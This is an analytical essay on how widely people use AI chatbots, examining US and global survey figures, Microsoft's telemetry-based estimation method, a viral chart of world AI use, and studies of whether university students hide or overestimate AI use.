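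Tracking AI adoption over time requires asking the same question each time. Pew asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" in the same words three times, and the share of adults who had used it rose from 18 percent in July 2023 to 23 percent in early 2024 and 34 percent in early 2025. Pew's general chatbot question can't show a trend because it changed between its two waves. Past-week figures from different pollsters can't be combined either, since they would show an implausible drop in AI use from about 57 percent in late 2025 to 50 percent in March 2026.

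The logistic curve becomes a straight line if one plots

$$\ln\frac{F}{K-F} = r\,(t-t_0)$$

against time, with $F$ the share that has adopted, $K$ the ceiling and $r$ the speed, as before. If the ceiling is 100 percent, a line through the first and last of Pew's three points gives $r = 0.53$ per year. It passes within a point of the middle one and predicts 46 percent for February 2026. Pew found 44 percent that month, on the narrower question of whether people ever use ChatGPT.

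The four surveys fit equally well with everyone eventually using ChatGPT and with two in five adults never using it. A curve with a ceiling of 60 percent gives $r = 0.69$, also passes within a percentage point of the middle observation, and predicts 43 percent for February 2026. The two curves separate only later, reaching 71 percent with universal adoption and 55 percent with the lower ceiling in early 2028.

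### Fast by historical standards

There is a serious case that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that half of American adults were using language models by January 2025, and called this "one of the fastest, if not the fastest" adoption rates of any major technology.

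The best-known comparison of generative AI with earlier technologies is by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, they found that 39.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. Their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compares such figures with those for earlier technologies, counting from the release of each one's first mass-market product. About 20 percent of people used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and about 20 percent used a computer three years after the IBM PC went on sale in 1981. By this measure, generative AI spread about twice as fast as the internet.

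Older Americans also seem to have adopted AI quickly. In Epoch AI's 2025 poll, about 34 percent of respondents aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week. Internet use among Americans of that age reached a similar level around 2007, twelve years after 1995, and smartphone ownership did so around 2015 or 2016. Pew's estimate for chatbots in this age group is lower, at 23 percent, but even that would be quick adoption for a product a little over three years old.

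One objection is that chatbots had an easier start. A computer cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, and going online in 1995 usually required already having one. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that most people owned. This explains why adoption was faster, but it was still faster. The choice of starting date is a bigger problem, because language models existed before ChatGPT. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, adoption took four years to reach 39.6 percent instead of two.

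Even with the most favourable dates, adoption can be fast while half the country still doesn't use chatbots, because speed is the slope of the adoption curve and the adoption rate is its height. A rise from nothing to 49 percent in 39 months is a gain of about 15 points a year. With a ceiling of 100 percent and the value of $r$ from Pew's ChatGPT figures, a logistic curve reaches its top speed, about 13 points a year, when 50 percent are still non-users. People who correctly see AI spreading at its top speed are therefore wrong to conclude that nearly everyone already uses it.

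### Who uses chatbots and who does not

Age makes the largest difference in Pew's data. Sixty-six percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, as do 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. Use also rises with income, from 41 percent of lower-income adults to 49 percent of middle-income adults and 66 percent of upper-income adults, a tier that begins at about $156,000 a year for a family of three. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 49 and 50 percent.

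The Brookings researchers commissioned a survey of 1,163 adults in June 2025 and found that generative AI use rose with education. Among people with a bachelor's degree, 67 percent used it for at least one personal purpose, compared with 60 percent of those with some college and 46 percent of those who had stopped at high school. About 20 percent of both college groups used AI daily, compared with 8 percent of people who had never been to college.

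A Census Bureau survey from the same month, summarised in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), found a larger gradient. Use ran from 40.2 percent in households with incomes under $25,000 to 76.7 percent in those with $150,000 or more. USAFacts presents the overall figure as 57 percent of Americans, but the Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. If two adults in a household each had an independent 34.5 percent chance of using AI, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.655² ≈ 0.57). Couples tend to be alike, so the true share of individuals probably lies between 34.5 and 57 percent. Bigger households are also more likely to include a user, so if richer households are bigger, part of the income gradient is due to household size.

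The gap between men and women has changed the most. In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and found that women used the technology less than men almost everywhere. In Pew's 2024 survey, usage was 11 points higher among men. In February 2026, 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots, a difference small enough to be sampling error. Gottfried and colleagues conclude that the gap in overall use has closed.

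Men are still more likely than women to use chatbots regularly, with 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women using them daily. Among chatbot users, 54 percent of men and 43 percent of women are daily users. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, so its figures cannot show whether the gap in daily use is also shrinking.

These gaps allow a partial test of Weinberg's bubble idea. If all of a journalist's or programmer's acquaintances had high incomes, then on Pew's figures 66 percent of them would use chatbots. That is well above 49 percent, but a third still would not. Pew's highest figure for any group is 70 percent, for Asian adults. Demographic differences of this size can make AI use look more common than it is, but not universal.

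To get there, users must know one another for other reasons, such as working in the same trade. If a user in the upper-income group reserves half of their ties for other users, as in the earlier example of homophily, the share of their acquaintances who use AI rises to 83 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.66). If the other 17 percent seldom mention that they don't use AI, "everyone" begins to seem like a fair summary. None of these surveys measured who knows whom, so Weinberg's explanation remains plausible but untested.

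### Why half the country abstains

Pew Research Center asked non-users of chatbots how much each of five possible reasons applied to them (*Why don't people use chatbots?*, 2026). The most common major reasons were a lack of interest (60 percent), concern about their personal information (54 percent) and distrust of the answers (45 percent). Twenty-nine percent said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. Only 3 percent gave much weight to what other people might think.

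Weinberg infers from the surveys that a large part of the population is deliberately limiting its use of AI. The answers about privacy and accuracy partly support this, but the most common reason people gave was a lack of interest, which is not deliberate restraint.

Few non-users expected to start using a chatbot within 12 months. Five percent thought it extremely or very likely, 16 percent somewhat likely, and 67 percent unlikely, including 40 percent who said "not at all likely". The other 12 percent were unsure. If everyone who thought it at least somewhat likely did start, and no current user stopped, about 60 percent of adults would be using chatbots by February 2027. However, people are poor judges of their own future habits, and this estimate may already be too low.

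### Surveys since February 2026

Weinberg wrote that AI use had not changed much in the past six months to a year, which was a fair description of late 2025. In the Blue Rose surveys, the share using AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5 percent in early summer to 38.9 percent in November.

The claim that everyone uses AI is a poor description of 2026. Edison Research found that past-week use rose from 52 percent in early February to 65 percent in mid-May, the headline figure in SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026). Each sample had about 1,000 people. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so chance alone would almost never produce a 13-point rise. It is still hard to believe that use rose by the full 13 points in three months, and the result would be more convincing if another pollster had found it independently.

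*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report for Elon University, found that 65 percent of adults had used a language model in the past week. Its survey ran on the same five days as Edison's, 14 to 18 May, so the two figures probably come from the same interviews and don't confirm each other. The report compares the 65 percent with 52 percent in early 2025, but this comparison is also doubtful. In Elon's January 2025 survey, 48 percent of users said they used language models less often than several times a week. The 52 percent therefore looks like the share of adults who used them at all, in which case weekly use has grown by more than 13 points.

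Data on how often people use AI offer better support. Edelman found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* found that, among people familiar with AI tools, the share who "often" use them rose from 17 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in 2026, and the share who never do fell from 26 to 17 percent. However, Ipsos updated the examples in its question to include Copilot and Gemini, which may have reminded some respondents that they were users.

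By the middle of 2026, perhaps two-thirds of American adults were using AI in a given week, and about one in five were using it almost every day. A headline saying that "most people" use AI would have been accurate by Edison's measure, but one saying that "everyone" does would have been wrong about roughly a third of adults.

There is little later evidence. Van Green still put chatbot use at "about half" of adults in October 2026, but he was citing Pew's survey from February. Epoch AI and Ipsos polled 2,015 adults that same month and plan to repeat their core questions every month. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that the wording has changed again. Respondents now answer about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and the highest answer is "5 or more days", so after the summer the polls cannot count people who use AI at least six days a week.

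## The chart that said 84 percent of humanity had never used AI

In February 2026, when polls found that about half of American adults used chatbots, a chart that made AI use look rare spread on X. Each of its 2,500 dots stood for 3.2 million people and was coloured by how they used AI.

| Colour | Label | People | Share of humanity | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Never used AI | 6.8 billion | 84 percent | about 2,100 |
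| Green | Free chatbot user | 1.3 billion | 16 percent | about 400 |
| Yellow | Pays $20 a month for AI | 15–25 million | 0.3 percent | 5 to 8 |
| Red | Uses AI coding tools | 2–5 million | 0.04 percent | 1 or 2 |

Many people who shared the chart took it as a lesson about their own surroundings. DeepakNess (2026), in *Worldwide AI users in Feb 2026*, wrote that it shows "how great of a bubble you live in", and found it a slight relief from the panic on social media. 100 School's newsletter *84% of people have never used AI* describes one camp that saw the grey dots as a market nobody had reached yet and another that saw them as people who would never see the chart.

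### Where the numbers came from

100 School and Nguyen's *ONLY ~15–25M (~0.3%) pay for AI* (2026) credit the chart to Damian Player, whom Nguyen identifies as chief executive of Agent Integrator. Both accounts are second-hand, and DeepakNess was unsure which post was the original.

The figures for the grey and green dots most likely come from Microsoft. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) estimated that "16.3 percent of the world's population" used generative AI in the second half of 2025. In a population of 8.1 billion, that is 1.32 billion users and 6.78 billion non-users, which round to the chart's two large numbers. 100 School suggested that DataReportal's estimate of 1 to 1.5 billion users would make the grey area slightly smaller, but the chart's 1.3 billion already falls within that range.

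### How Microsoft estimates a country's AI use

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with telemetry from Windows computers and tablets whose owners have agreed to share diagnostic data. The researchers use these records to calculate the share of a country's active Windows users who visited at least one of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot.

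In some countries, particularly in Europe, few people share their data. When a country's sharing rate is below the world average, Misra and colleagues mix its result with the global one. For example, a country with half the average sharing rate gets an estimate that is half its own result and half the global result.

Next they allow for people who have no computer. They count the active Windows devices in a country, divide by Windows's market share to estimate the number of computers and tablets of all makes, and divide again by the number of people aged 15 to 64. This gives the number of devices per working-age person, $d$, which they convert to a factor that runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices to 1 in a country at the 90th percentile:

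$$\text{device factor} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{90} - d_{\min}}$$

Multiplying the share of Windows users who visited an AI tool by this factor gives $D$, the estimated share of working-age people who use AI on a computer or tablet. Phones come last. Misra and colleagues multiply $D$ by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to get $M$, the share who use AI on a phone, and then subtract the people they would otherwise count twice:

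$$\text{AI user share} = D + M - DM$$

Suppose 30 percent of a country's Windows users visited an AI tool and the device factor is 0.6. Then $D$ is 18 percent. If phones generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, $M$ is 27 percent, and the final share is 18 + 27 − 4.9 = 40 percent. Less than half of that comes from what Microsoft observed. With a traffic ratio of 1, the same Windows data would give 33 percent.

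The last step assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split the rest of their browsing, which Misra and colleagues admit is hard to check. It also treats phone use and computer use as independent. But people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, so the formula subtracts too little for this overlap and makes the total slightly too high.

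Microsoft's reports also mention a correction for internet access, but the formula has no separate term for it. The device count probably partly corrects for access, because a computer has to go online to send telemetry.

### What the 90-minute threshold applies to

Misra and colleagues include only users with at least 90 minutes of "usage time" in a month, but don't say what they must be using. Weinberg took this to mean time spent using AI when he cited Microsoft's figure for the United States. In April 2026, Our World in Data, a research website that republishes the figures, described the wording as unclear in its notes to *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). By 7 May it had renamed the page *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) and concluded that the threshold covers all the activity Microsoft tracks.

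The reason Misra and colleagues give for the threshold supports the later reading. They wanted to exclude people who barely use their Windows computer, perhaps because they do most things on another device, since such people could "skew our AI usage numbers downward". If 20 of 100 Windows users switch the computer on twice a month and never open a chatbot on it, and 24 of the other 80 visit an AI tool, the share of AI users is 24 percent with the 20 included and 30 percent without them. A minimum amount of time spent on AI would instead lower the share, because it would remove light users of AI from the 24.

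Weinberg's reading is therefore almost certainly wrong. Someone who spends two hours a month on a Windows computer and asks ChatGPT one question counts as an AI user. Weinberg used his reading as evidence for his estimate that a third of Americans use AI actively, but the surveys he also cites don't depend on it.

### What the labels got wrong

Grey on the chart means "never used AI", but Microsoft's figure covers only six months, so anyone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave up would be grey despite having used it. American polls from February 2026 give a rough idea of how many such people there are. 63 percent of adults told YouGov they had used AI, while 49 percent told Pew they use a chatbot. If the same ratio held worldwide, 16.3 percent of people using AI tools would imply that about 21 percent had ever used one (16.3 × 63/49) and 79 percent had not.

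The chart also applies a percentage for people aged 15 to 64 to the whole population. About 65 percent of the world's population, or 5.3 billion people, is in that age range, and 16.3 percent of 5.3 billion is about 860 million. The chart's figure of 1.3 billion would be right only if people under 15 and over 64 used AI at the same rate. If none of them used it, users would make up 10.6 percent of humanity.

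Microsoft encouraged this mistake by describing its own figure as a share of the world's population, and may have made the same mistake before in its *AI Diffusion Report*, which said that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools. Misra and colleagues' estimate at the time was 15 percent of the working-age population, or about 800 million people. Fifteen percent of all 8.1 billion people is 1.2 billion, which suggests that the report applied the working-age percentage to the whole population.

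These two errors largely cancel out. Taking 65 percent of the 21 percent who may have tried an AI tool leaves 13.6 percent of humanity, so about 86 percent would never have used one. If children and older people used AI at half the working-age rate, the figure would be 83 percent. The chart's 84 percent is a reasonable reading of Microsoft's data if "AI" means the 19 tools on Microsoft's list. That list leaves out the AI features in office software and search engines, as well as popular chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao in China.

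The yellow dots are harder to defend. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users for February 2026, according to a collection of AI statistics by Digital Applied (2026). It put its paying subscribers at 50 million, which is 0.6 percent of humanity, or 16 dots where the chart had five to eight. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI also sells a plan for less than $20 a month. But for the chart's upper figure of 25 million to be correct, at least half of OpenAI's subscribers would have to be on the cheaper plan, even if nobody paid $20 to any of its competitors.

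The meaning of the red dots changed as the chart spread. DeepakNess describes them as users of "AI coding scaffolds", which are programs that let a model edit and run code by itself. Harmless Acceleration's *The 84% Gray / The AI Era You Think You're In Hasn't Started* (2026) describes them as everyone who uses AI to write code. That is a much larger group, since any chatbot will write code on request, even for people who pay nothing.

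### The claim that half of humanity uses AI

Two months after the chart, Simon Kemp announced that "Half of humanity uses AI" in *Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report* (Kemp, 2026), part of a long-running series on internet use that the marketing agency We Are Social publishes. In late 2025, the market research company GWI had surveyed more than 240,000 internet users aged 16 and over in 54 large economies, and 81.2 percent had used some form of AI in the past month. Kemp applied that percentage to all 4.95 billion internet users in the age group and got 4.02 billion people, or 48.6 percent of humanity.

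To reach more than half of the world's population, Kemp added that 10 percent of internet users under 16 very probably use AI too. There are about 1.17 billion of them, so this adds 117 million people and brings the total to 4.14 billion. That is almost exactly 50 percent of the 8.28 billion people alive in April 2026, though Kemp says it is more than half.

Kemp's result is so far from the chart's mainly because GWI counted AI features inside other products, such as Microsoft Office and the design program Canva. For tools like ChatGPT alone, Kemp reports 2.42 billion active users, or 29.2 percent of humanity, and warns that some may be duplicates.

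Another 2026 headline put the share of the world using generative AI at 53 percent, or about 4.4 billion people. That would be 72 percent of everyone online and nearly twice Kemp's own figure for generative AI. In Microsoft's ranking for early 2026, only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were above 53 percent. The figure would be plausible for adults in a rich country, and it is close to what US polls found at the time, but it is not credible for the whole world unless it includes AI built into other software.

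| Estimate | What counts as use | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in Digital Applied | ChatGPT, weekly, February 2026 | 0.9 billion | 11 percent |
| Microsoft | One of 19 tools, ages 15 to 64, January–March 2026 | about 0.94 billion | 11 percent |
| Kemp | Generative AI tools, April 2026 | 2.42 billion | 29 percent |
| Kemp | Any AI in the past month, online adults, late 2025 | 4.02 billion | 49 percent |

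### Is Microsoft's estimate too low?

The top two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Microsoft's 940 million people include users of DeepSeek, Gemini and 16 other tools besides ChatGPT. They also include users in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT and where Misra and colleagues had already counted more than 195 million AI users in 2025. Subtracting China's users leaves about 745 million people in the rest of the world who used any of the tools over three months, which is fewer than OpenAI's count for ChatGPT alone in a single week. Either OpenAI is counting many people more than once, or Microsoft is missing many users, or both.

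American surveys suggest that Microsoft misses a lot of AI users. It estimated that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026. In early March, Ipsos found that 50 percent of adults had used it in the past week alone, and its sample included people over 64, who use AI less. Ipsos's list of services may have led some people to overstate their use, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

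Phones are a plausible cause. If people use chatbots on their phones more than their general browsing would suggest, Microsoft's scaling will undercount them, and the undercount will grow as AI use moves to phones. This would also help explain why Microsoft's estimate has grown so slowly. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 400 million to 900 million in the year to February 2026, while Microsoft's global share rose only from 15.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 17.8 percent in early 2026. A weekly count would also rise if existing users came back more often.

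If Microsoft undercounts other countries as much as it seems to undercount the United States, about 28 percent of the world's working-age people (17.8 × 50/31.3), or 1.5 billion, would have been using AI in early 2026. This is only a rough guess, but it falls between Microsoft's figure and Kemp's. Even with this large correction, more than four-fifths of humanity would not be using these tools, so the chart's central point, that AI enthusiasts are a small minority of the world's people, would still hold.

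### Differences between countries

Because Microsoft applies the same method everywhere, its figures are more useful for comparing countries and following trends than for estimating the absolute level of adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the figures up to March 2026. Microsoft released its second-quarter report on 21 September, and the second-quarter figures below come from a report by อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), a Thai news agency, and from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

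| Share of people aged 15 to 64 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1 percent | 16.3 percent | 17.8 percent | 18.8 percent |
| Global North | 22.9 percent | 24.7 percent | 27.5 percent | 28.8 percent |
| Global South | 13.1 percent | 14.1 percent | 15.4 percent | 16.2 percent |
| UAE | 59.4 percent | 64.0 percent | 70.1 percent | 73.3 percent |
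| Singapore | 58.6 percent | 60.9 percent | 63.4 percent | 64.3 percent |
| South Korea | 25.9 percent | 30.7 percent | 37.1 percent | 40.6 percent |
| United States | 26.3 percent | 28.3 percent | 31.3 percent | 33.0 percent |

The two news reports give different second-quarter figures for the UAE. IT之家 gives 70.1 percent, which is the first-quarter figure, while อินโฟเควสท์ gives 73.3 percent. The higher number fits better with *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026), which reports that the country is extending its lead over Singapore. At 70.1 percent, that lead would have shrunk.

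The United States, where many of the best-known AI companies are based, ranks only 21st. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) has a misleading headline, since the American share rose by 1.7 points in the second quarter and only the country's rank did not change. South Korea climbed fastest. Microsoft attributes its rise during 2025 to government policy, better Korean-language models and a craze for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

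Richer countries tend to use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per person, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Microsoft describes a widening divide between the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but hardly changed in relative terms. AI use was about 1.75 times as common in the North as in the South at the start and 1.78 times at the end.

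Part of this gap comes from differences in internet access. Microsoft reports that 90.1 percent of people in the North and 65.7 percent in the South have internet access. Dividing the first-quarter figures by these percentages gives about 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South, which shrinks the gap from 12 points to about 7. In Zambia the share rises from 12 percent of working-age people to 34 percent of those online, and in Pakistan from 10 to 33 percent. Misra and colleagues conclude that poor access limits AI use in such countries more than a lack of interest does. But their method may exaggerate this, because the minimum device factor of 0.1 raises the estimates for countries where hardly anyone has a computer.

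GWI's survey produces almost the reverse ranking. Kenya comes first, with 97.5 percent of online adults using some form of AI in the past month, compared with 71.5 percent in the United States and 62.8 percent in the United Kingdom. Misra and colleagues put Kenya at 8 percent of working-age people, or 22 percent of those online. A likely reason for the different order is that Kenyans who answer online surveys are unusually well connected, while Microsoft's data come mainly from computers in a country where many people go online by phone. GWI's broader definition of AI can't explain why the order changes.

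Microsoft has too little data to measure some countries individually, so it gives them a regional average. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, therefore has the same 2025 figure as Ghana and Niger, 8.71 percent.

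## Students asked about their own use and their classmates' use

In the winter of 2024–25, researchers asked undergraduates at the University of Chicago and Middlebury College in Vermont about their own AI use and their classmates' use. In Chicago, the rate students gave for their classmates was 30 percentage points higher than the rate they reported for themselves, and the researchers concluded that students were hiding their own use. At Middlebury, students overestimated their classmates' use by about 4 points or underestimated it by 17, depending on how use is defined.

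### The Chicago survey

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) describes an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates. About 60 percent said they used AI, and about 90 percent said their peers did. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, Alex Imas said that when students were asked how many days per week they and their peers used AI, the median answer for peers was four to five, while the most common answer for themselves was zero to one.

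Psychologists call this method indirect questioning. Researchers ask people about their peers' behaviour to learn about behaviour that people may not admit to. A student who feels ashamed of using ChatGPT on an essay may deny it, but has no reason to deny that friends do the same. A University of Chicago article about the study explains that both answers should be estimates of the same number, because respondents belong to the same population as their peers. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference between the two answers to social desirability bias.

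Imas expects the gap to reverse in a workplace that encourages AI, because employees who avoid it would exaggerate their own use. Researchers can also protect respondents by randomizing some of their answers. Suppose each student privately tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads and tells the truth on tails. If 80 percent say "yes", about 60 percent are users (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8), but nobody can tell which ones. Imas thinks this method works less well when people don't want to admit the behaviour even to themselves.

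Imas thinks the true figure is "closer to 90%" than to 60%, partly because of seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops from the back of a classroom. But Imas acknowledges that nobody can be sure without records of what students do on their computers.

### Hiding one's own use or misjudging other people's

Let $s$ be the share of students who say they use AI, $g$ their average estimate of the share of peers who do, and $t$ the true share. Then

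$$g - s = (t - s) + (g - t)$$

The first bracket is concealment and the second is overestimation. If 90 and 60 percent are the right values for $g$ and $s$, the brackets add up to 30 points regardless of how many students actually use AI. If 85 percent do, concealment accounts for 25 points and overestimation for 5. If 65 percent do, concealment accounts for 5 points and overestimation for 25.

To find out which was more important, Ling and colleagues showed the two percentages to other students and asked them to explain the difference in their own words. This second survey had 98 undergraduates, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. Most of the explanations involved shame. Students said admitting to AI use was like admitting they were "lazy" or unable to do the work alone, and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. *Underreporting of AI use* therefore calls social desirability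 bias "a key driver" of the error in surveys of AI use in its abstract.

These answers are good evidence that students have a motive to hide their use, but much weaker evidence of how many of the 338 did so, because the 98 had no records of anyone's behaviour. A student who already believes that nearly everyone uses AI will conclude that many of the 40 percent who denied it were lying, and that conclusion is mistaken if the belief is.

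One of the 98 took the opposite view, that few students rely on chatbots for coursework and that others wrongly assume most do. Ling and colleagues accept this possibility. Students hear classmates talk about ChatGPT and see it on laptop screens.

Yet many students try to hide their AI use. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly said they concealed it from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. The interviews support the idea that students are ashamed, but they also undermine indirect questioning, which works only if people know what their peers do.

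Surveys about drinking produce the same pattern of answers, but researchers usually interpret it in the opposite way. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate how many of their peers drink heavily, take drugs or have casual sex, and that those who think "everyone else is doing it" are more likely to join in. More than 25 years ago, colleges began to worry that their warnings about binge drinking were encouraging it. Many switched to publicising statistics showing that most students drank in moderation, and some public health officials say fewer students then reported drinking heavily.

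However, Imas gives binge drinking as an example of something students underreport. Both errors can occur together. A fall in reported drinking doesn't prove that students drank less, since a campaign that presents moderation as normal could also make heavy drinkers less willing to admit it. A college that copied the campaign for AI would tell students that 40 percent of their classmates don't use it, which would be false if Imas is right.

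A list experiment can detect concealment without asking anyone to guess about their peers. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless activities and ask how many they have done, but not which. The other half get the same list with one sensitive activity added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20 percent of people have done the sensitive activity. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter article about their work, puts the real rate at nearly three times what students admitted.

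But cheating is a more sensitive subject than use. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a survey by Igor Chirikov and colleagues of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. About two-thirds used generative AI. Using an indirect method, the researchers found that at least 9 percent of those users had cheated with it, or about 6 percent of all students. Chirikov calls the estimate conservative, partly because students had to recognise that they had broken the rules. A student can hide that a chatbot wrote their essay but freely admit that it explained a lecture. Imas's team asked a very general question about use, which should have been easier to answer honestly than one about cheating.

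Indirect methods can also go wrong. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that techniques for reducing social desirability bias sometimes confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

### Whether the typical student uses AI

It is also possible that the Chicago students neither lied nor misjudged one another. That depends on how the researchers worded the question about peers, and the published accounts paraphrase it differently. Imas refers to "a representative friend", The Hechinger Report to "the average student on campus", and the university article to "your peers".

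If 60 of the 100 students on a campus use AI, the typical student uses AI. If all 100 were honest and perfectly informed, 60 would say that they use it, and all 100 would say that the typical student does. The gap would be 40 points, more than the researchers found in Chicago.

If students say "yes" whenever they think more than half of their peers use AI, the 90 percent is the share who hold that belief, not an estimate of how many students use AI. Suppose students' estimates of their peers' use follow a bell curve with an average of 63 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. Then 90 percent of students would estimate more than half and say "yes", although the average estimate is only 3 points above the 60 percent who say they use AI. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the average would have to be about 76 percent to produce the same result.

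Asking about "a representative friend" creates a similar problem. If each student knows 15 others, picked at random from a campus where 60 percent use AI, about 79 percent of students will know more users than non-users. If each knows 41, about 90 percent will. All of these students could truthfully say that a representative friend uses AI.

The 30-point gap probably compares two different quantities, so the equation above cannot be used to divide it into concealment and overestimation. Imas says the researchers asked exactly the same questions about students and their peers, including a yes-or-no one, and The Hechinger Report says that 90 percent of students believed the average student uses AI. The abstract's phrase "90% of their peers" could instead describe a question that asked each student for a percentage. In that case the objection would fail, because honest and well-informed answers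 would average 60.

### The gap in days per week

The answers about days per week are harder to explain this way. If 40 percent of students never use AI, the median student can use it four days a week only if at least half of all students, or five in six users, use it that often. Students who took "average" to mean the mean would have even less reason to say four to five days. The mean would be only 4.2 days (0.6 × 7) even if every user used AI seven days a week.

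The contrast is less stark than Imas makes it sound, because it compares the median estimate for peers with the most common answer students gave about themselves. Students who don't use AI all fall into the zero-to-one-day category. They make up 40 percent of the sample, so that category would probably be the largest even if most users were enthusiastic.

Students may also have pictured a peer who uses AI, especially if they had just said that their peers do. Henricksen and Gallagher (2026) show how much this matters in *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*, based on a spring 2026 survey of 329 students at an unnamed university.

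| Reported use of generative AI | Students | Share of all students | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 51 | 16 percent | – |
| Once a week | 47 | 14 percent | 17 percent |
| Two or three times a week | 84 | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| Four to six times a week | 70 | 21 percent | 25 percent |
| Daily | 77 | 23 percent | 28 percent |

The median student in this survey used AI two or three times a week, and the median user four to six times. At this university, an answer of "four to five days" would have been too high for a typical student but about right for a typical user. The objection about the typical student therefore does not remove the Chicago gap in days, but part of that gap could still come from how students understood the question. The rest could be concealment, overestimation or both.

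### Middlebury College, where students estimated a share

At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes avoided the problem of the typical student by asking what percentage of the college's students "regularly use" generative AI, with separate answers for schoolwork and leisure. They emailed all 2,760 students, of whom 739 began the survey and 634 answered enough questions to include in the analysis. They weighted the answers to match the college's mix of majors. The average estimate for schoolwork was 65.2 percent.

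Contractor and Reyes compare this with the 61.6 percent of students who use AI at least occasionally, meaning a few times a month, and conclude that students slightly overestimate their classmates' use. But students had to decide for themselves what "regularly" meant, and other thresholds give very different results.

| What counts as use | Share of students | Error in the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
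| Any use during the semester | 82.5 percent | 17 points too low |
| At least a few times a month | 61.6 percent | 4 points too high |
| At least a few times a week | 36.8 percent | 28 points too high |
| Daily or almost daily | 10.6 percent | 55 points too high |

The second row is slightly uncertain, because the detailed frequencies that Contractor and Reyes report add up to 59.0 percent, which would make the overestimate 6 points. Whether "regular use" means monthly or weekly use has a much larger effect on the result. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a month might not call that regular use, and if most students felt the same way, they overestimated their classmates' use by nearly as much as the whole Chicago gap. If they counted anyone who had ever used AI for an assignment, they underestimated their classmates' use.

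The two questions also cover slightly different activities. Students estimated how many of their peers used AI for schoolwork, but they reported how often they themselves used it during the academic semester in general. If some students counted leisure use in their own answers, the true rates for schoolwork are lower than those in the table and the overestimates are larger.

The Middlebury results also suggest an explanation for the Chicago gap that doesn't involve shame. About 23.5 percent of Middlebury students used AI only a few times a semester. A student like that could honestly say "I don't use AI" and still count a classmate as a user after seeing ChatGPT on the classmate's screen once. Middlebury's adoption rate is 82.5 percent, not far below the figure Chicago students gave for their peers, but excluding these rare users lowers it to about 60 percent, the same as the figure Chicago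 students gave for themselves. No one has tested whether Chicago students applied a stricter standard to themselves, but if they did, that could explain much of the gap.

Surveys at other colleges give some support to Imas's belief that the true rate in Chicago is high. *The Middlebury Campus*, a student newspaper, found that 85.2 percent of its 1,026 respondents used AI in their classes, and Contractor and Reyes cite a spring 2024 survey in which 87.5 percent of Harvard undergraduates used it. But students in both surveys were reporting their own use, so shame does not always stop them from admitting it. At Middlebury, 13.4 percent even said they would probably use AI in a class that banned it.

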